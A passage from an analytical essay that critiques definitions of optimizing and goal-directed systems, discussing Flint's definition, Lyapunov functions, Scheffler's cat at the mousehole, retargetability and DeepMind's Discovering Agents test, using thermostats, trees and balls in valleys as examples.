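Whether the target counts as small also depends on the choice of scale. If the room can start anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees, the range from 19 to 21 is 2 per cent of the basin. On a scale of temperature squared, it is 0.8 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier definition Flint discusses, measured optimization by how improbable it would be for a result at least as good to arise spontaneously. In bits, the number of times the basin must be halved to reach the size of the target, this is 5.6 on the first scale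 and 7.0 on the second. Fixing a probability for every starting state removes the dependence on scale, but the strength of the optimization then depends on those probabilities as well as on the room.

### A function that always falls

People often say that an optimizing system must be minimizing some function, and hope that the function will reveal the system's goal. Such a function nearly always exists. Mathematicians proved in the 1940s and 1950s that if a system's equations are smooth enough and it has an asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning that nearby states stay near and converge to it, then there is a Lyapunov function on the equilibrium's whole basin of attraction. This function is lowest at the equilibrium and decreases along every other path in the basin.

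It is easy to see why this says so little. For a system that is sure to arrive somewhere, the time left until it arrives always goes down. A parcel in the post "minimizes" the time until delivery. For the room, the time left until x is within one degree of s is ln|x − s|. Another recipe adds up the squared distance from s over the whole future path, which gives

∫ (x₀ − s)²e⁻²ᵗ dt = (x₀ − s)²/2

with the integral running from now until forever. Both recipes construct the function from the motion, so, like the height of a cell's landscape, it cannot explain the motion.

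There are also too many such functions. In the room, (x − s)² always falls, and so does a lopsided version that multiplies it by 100 whenever the room is colder than s. If s is 20, the first function is 1 at 19 degrees and 25 at 25 degrees, so 19 counts as better. The lopsided version raises the value at 19 to 100, which makes 19 far worse than 25. The heater moves in the same way under both functions, so watching it cannot show which error its owner would prefer. To find out, one would have to offer the owner a choice between 19 and 25.

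The criterion "it minimizes something" does exclude a few systems. A frictionless pendulum keeps returning to earlier states, so no function of its state can keep falling. But a system without an attractor may still meet the criterion. While a car is moving, the total on its odometer keeps rising without settling, so the negative of the distance driven keeps falling.

### The cat at the mousehole

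All this concerns systems that reach their goals, but the philosopher Israel Scheffler asked about systems that do not. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, quotes his example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse with which the cat could reach a "definite correlation", so the 1943 definition does not give the cat the goal that everyone would attribute to it. Definitions based on success in past trials do little better, because an animal or a machine, such as the one with g = 2.5, may pursue something it never gets.

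Scheffler added a second difficulty, that of multiple goals. If behavior can be directed at a goal it fails to reach, the cat's crouching fits many different goals. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it is not crouching there for cream.

The usual repair is to define a goal by what would have happened. The cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one, had one appeared. Tugby shows that this fails in both directions. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse came out, the cat would take the salmon, even though it has been waiting for a mouse. A hawk that is trying to kill may always wound its prey instead, so the definition would give it the wrong goal. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the definition trivial, because it then means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it did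 not.

Tugby argues that one cannot list every possible obstacle instead, since there may be indefinitely many. That is a serious problem for a definition meant to cover every system. It matters less to an experimenter studying one cat, who can say beforehand that she will release a mouse at three distances, with no salmon present. She can also block the hole, and if the cat moves to another hole instead of to the kitchen, the cream hypothesis becomes less plausible. But these tests depend on assumptions about what the cat has noticed and how hungry it is, and a purely behavioural definition was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

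Some philosophers have proposed that a system's goal is whatever the system represents internally. This suits a thermostat with a dead boiler. If the room is at 8 degrees and the dial is at 20, an engineer would say that the goal is 20. But she knows how to read the dial because she has seen working thermostats, and Tugby doubts that very simple systems represent anything. He prefers to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of certain systems, one that explains how they would behave and isn't just the fact that they would behave that way. This idea fits the cat and the broken thermostat, but it leaves open how an observer should find out which power a system has.

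Flint's definition avoids part of the problem because it applies to whole systems. A room with a cat and a mouse may tend towards a caught mouse, while a room with only a cat is a different system and does not. This is consistent, but we can't use the definition to say what the cat in the second room is waiting for.

### The questions of the 1970s

The comparison with the catastrophe dispute is this report's own. Sussmann and Zahler's question about how a modeller had chosen the variables also applies to a target set, as does Wolpert's question about what the theory ruled out.

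The tree is a good test of the choice of variables. Flint takes its target to be a tree of maximum size, but every tree eventually becomes soil, whatever size it reached. He saw that any sealed system eventually runs down, and he offered two remedies. One can assume an outside source of power, or judge the system only up to some time T. Both are sensible, but the second makes the answer depend on T. The target may be a full-grown oak if T is 80 years, but it is leaf mould if T is 2,000 years. Anyone who picks 80 years because oaks are then at their best has used a prior idea of what oaks are for. Thom made the same kind of choice when he treated the adult animal, rather than the corpse, as the attractor.

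Which systems the definitions exclude depends on how one uses them. The feedback definition excludes the clock and the marble, and Sommerhoff's excludes the dog that always runs to the gate. Flint's excludes many systems if someone names the target set and the range of disturbances beforehand. For example, a building crew that stops work when one wall falls down does not tend towards a finished house under that disturbance. But if the target may be chosen afterwards, almost any system with friction meets the definition, as the billiard table does. "Optimizing" is then better understood as a relation between a system and a chosen set than as a property of the system.

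The four definitions make little use of theorems, and none appeals to anything like Thom's classification. The existence of a Lyapunov function is a theorem, but it follows from convergence and adds no evidence of a goal. Words such as "basin" and "attractor" might still lead a reader to think that mathematics had shown a tree to be an optimizer, when Flint had only applied a definition to it.

### What a defender can say

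Flint could answer that these are the wrong questions, because he offered a definition, which experiments can't refute, and Zeeman offered a model. Zeeman's model predicted hysteresis in dogs, and that prediction could have been wrong. Calling a tree an optimizing system adds no prediction beyond the convergence already observed or assumed.

That is a fair reply to a demand for data, but a definition can still be tested against the purpose it was proposed for. Flint claimed that his definition settles Filan's difficult cases, which one can check by applying it to bottles and billiard tables. A review below Flint's essay makes a complaint of this kind. The reviewer agrees that the tools are useful but says the definition is essentially that of an attractor and leaves out learning. On the reviewer's account, an agent can steer many different worlds to an outcome without knowing in advance which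 one it is in. If the definition omits that condition, the dangers of "optimization" include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these need very different remedies.

The reviewer also calls Flint's third condition redundant, since a system that is pushed but stays in its basin must converge anyway. This is true after a single push, but not under a steady stream of pushes. If someone warms the room by one degree every 0.1 units of time, the temperature ends up moving between 9.5 and 10.5 degrees above s, although no push takes it out of the basin. With three units between pushes, it gets back to within about 0.05 degrees of s each time. So it matters how quickly a system recovers, as well as whether it would recover eventually.

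Flint may also have wanted the breadth that his critics dislike. He knew that a ball in a valley satisfies his definition, and he placed it at the weak end of a scale. He treats optimizing systems as a wider class than agents, and counts trees as optimizing systems but not as agents. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, also calls an agent a special kind of optimization process, and says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring something about. This answers Nagel's worry that a term covering nearly everything is superfluous, provided someone explains what agents have that other optimizing systems lack, and "trying" is the word that the definitions of 1943 to 1977 were meant to explain.

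*Defining optimization*, from the same group, suggests that optimization can be a "transient or temporary property of a trajectory", and it would not count a capped bottle standing still as an optimizing system. By that standard, the room optimizes while it warms up and stops optimizing when it reaches 20 degrees. This matches how people talk about solving a problem, but it fits thermostats less well, because a thermostat is useful mostly for what it would do if the weather changed.

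The best defence is that Flint's scale can be measured. He proposed counting the kinds of perturbation that a system can absorb and measuring how large they can be. An experimenter could put a barrier across the valley at a hundred places chosen in advance and count how often the ball reaches the bottom with and without the robot. The test could show that the robot does not help. It would not give a single ranking, however. Flint points out that changing one bit in the robot's memory may disable it or make it push the ball uphill, whereas a ball on its own has no memory to corrupt. Which system is more robust therefore depends on how many barriers and how many corrupted bits the test includes.

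He also proposed to measure *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change can give a system a different target that it reaches just as well. A robot is retargetable because altering a few memory cells will make it put a vase on a different shelf. A ball in a valley generally is not, and a tree is an intermediate case because one would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once. Retargetability distinguishes the thermostat from the marble better than convergence does. Both have a constant s in the equation for the room, but turning a dial changes it for the thermostat, while changing it for the marble requires moving or reshaping the bowl.

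A cusp can imitate retargeting. Moving the hand slightly across certain edges of the diamond sends Zeeman's cardboard disk to a distant resting place. But near those edges the disk has only one other resting place, whereas a thermostat can hold any temperature on its dial. A fairer measure would therefore count the different targets that changes of a given size can produce.

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related test in *Discovering Agents*. They described agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could swap the wires so that the thermostat's "heat" signal turns on a cooler. An ordinary thermostat would keep sending the "heat" signal as the room got colder. A controller that learned from the result would start sending the opposite signal, and the room would return to 20 degrees.
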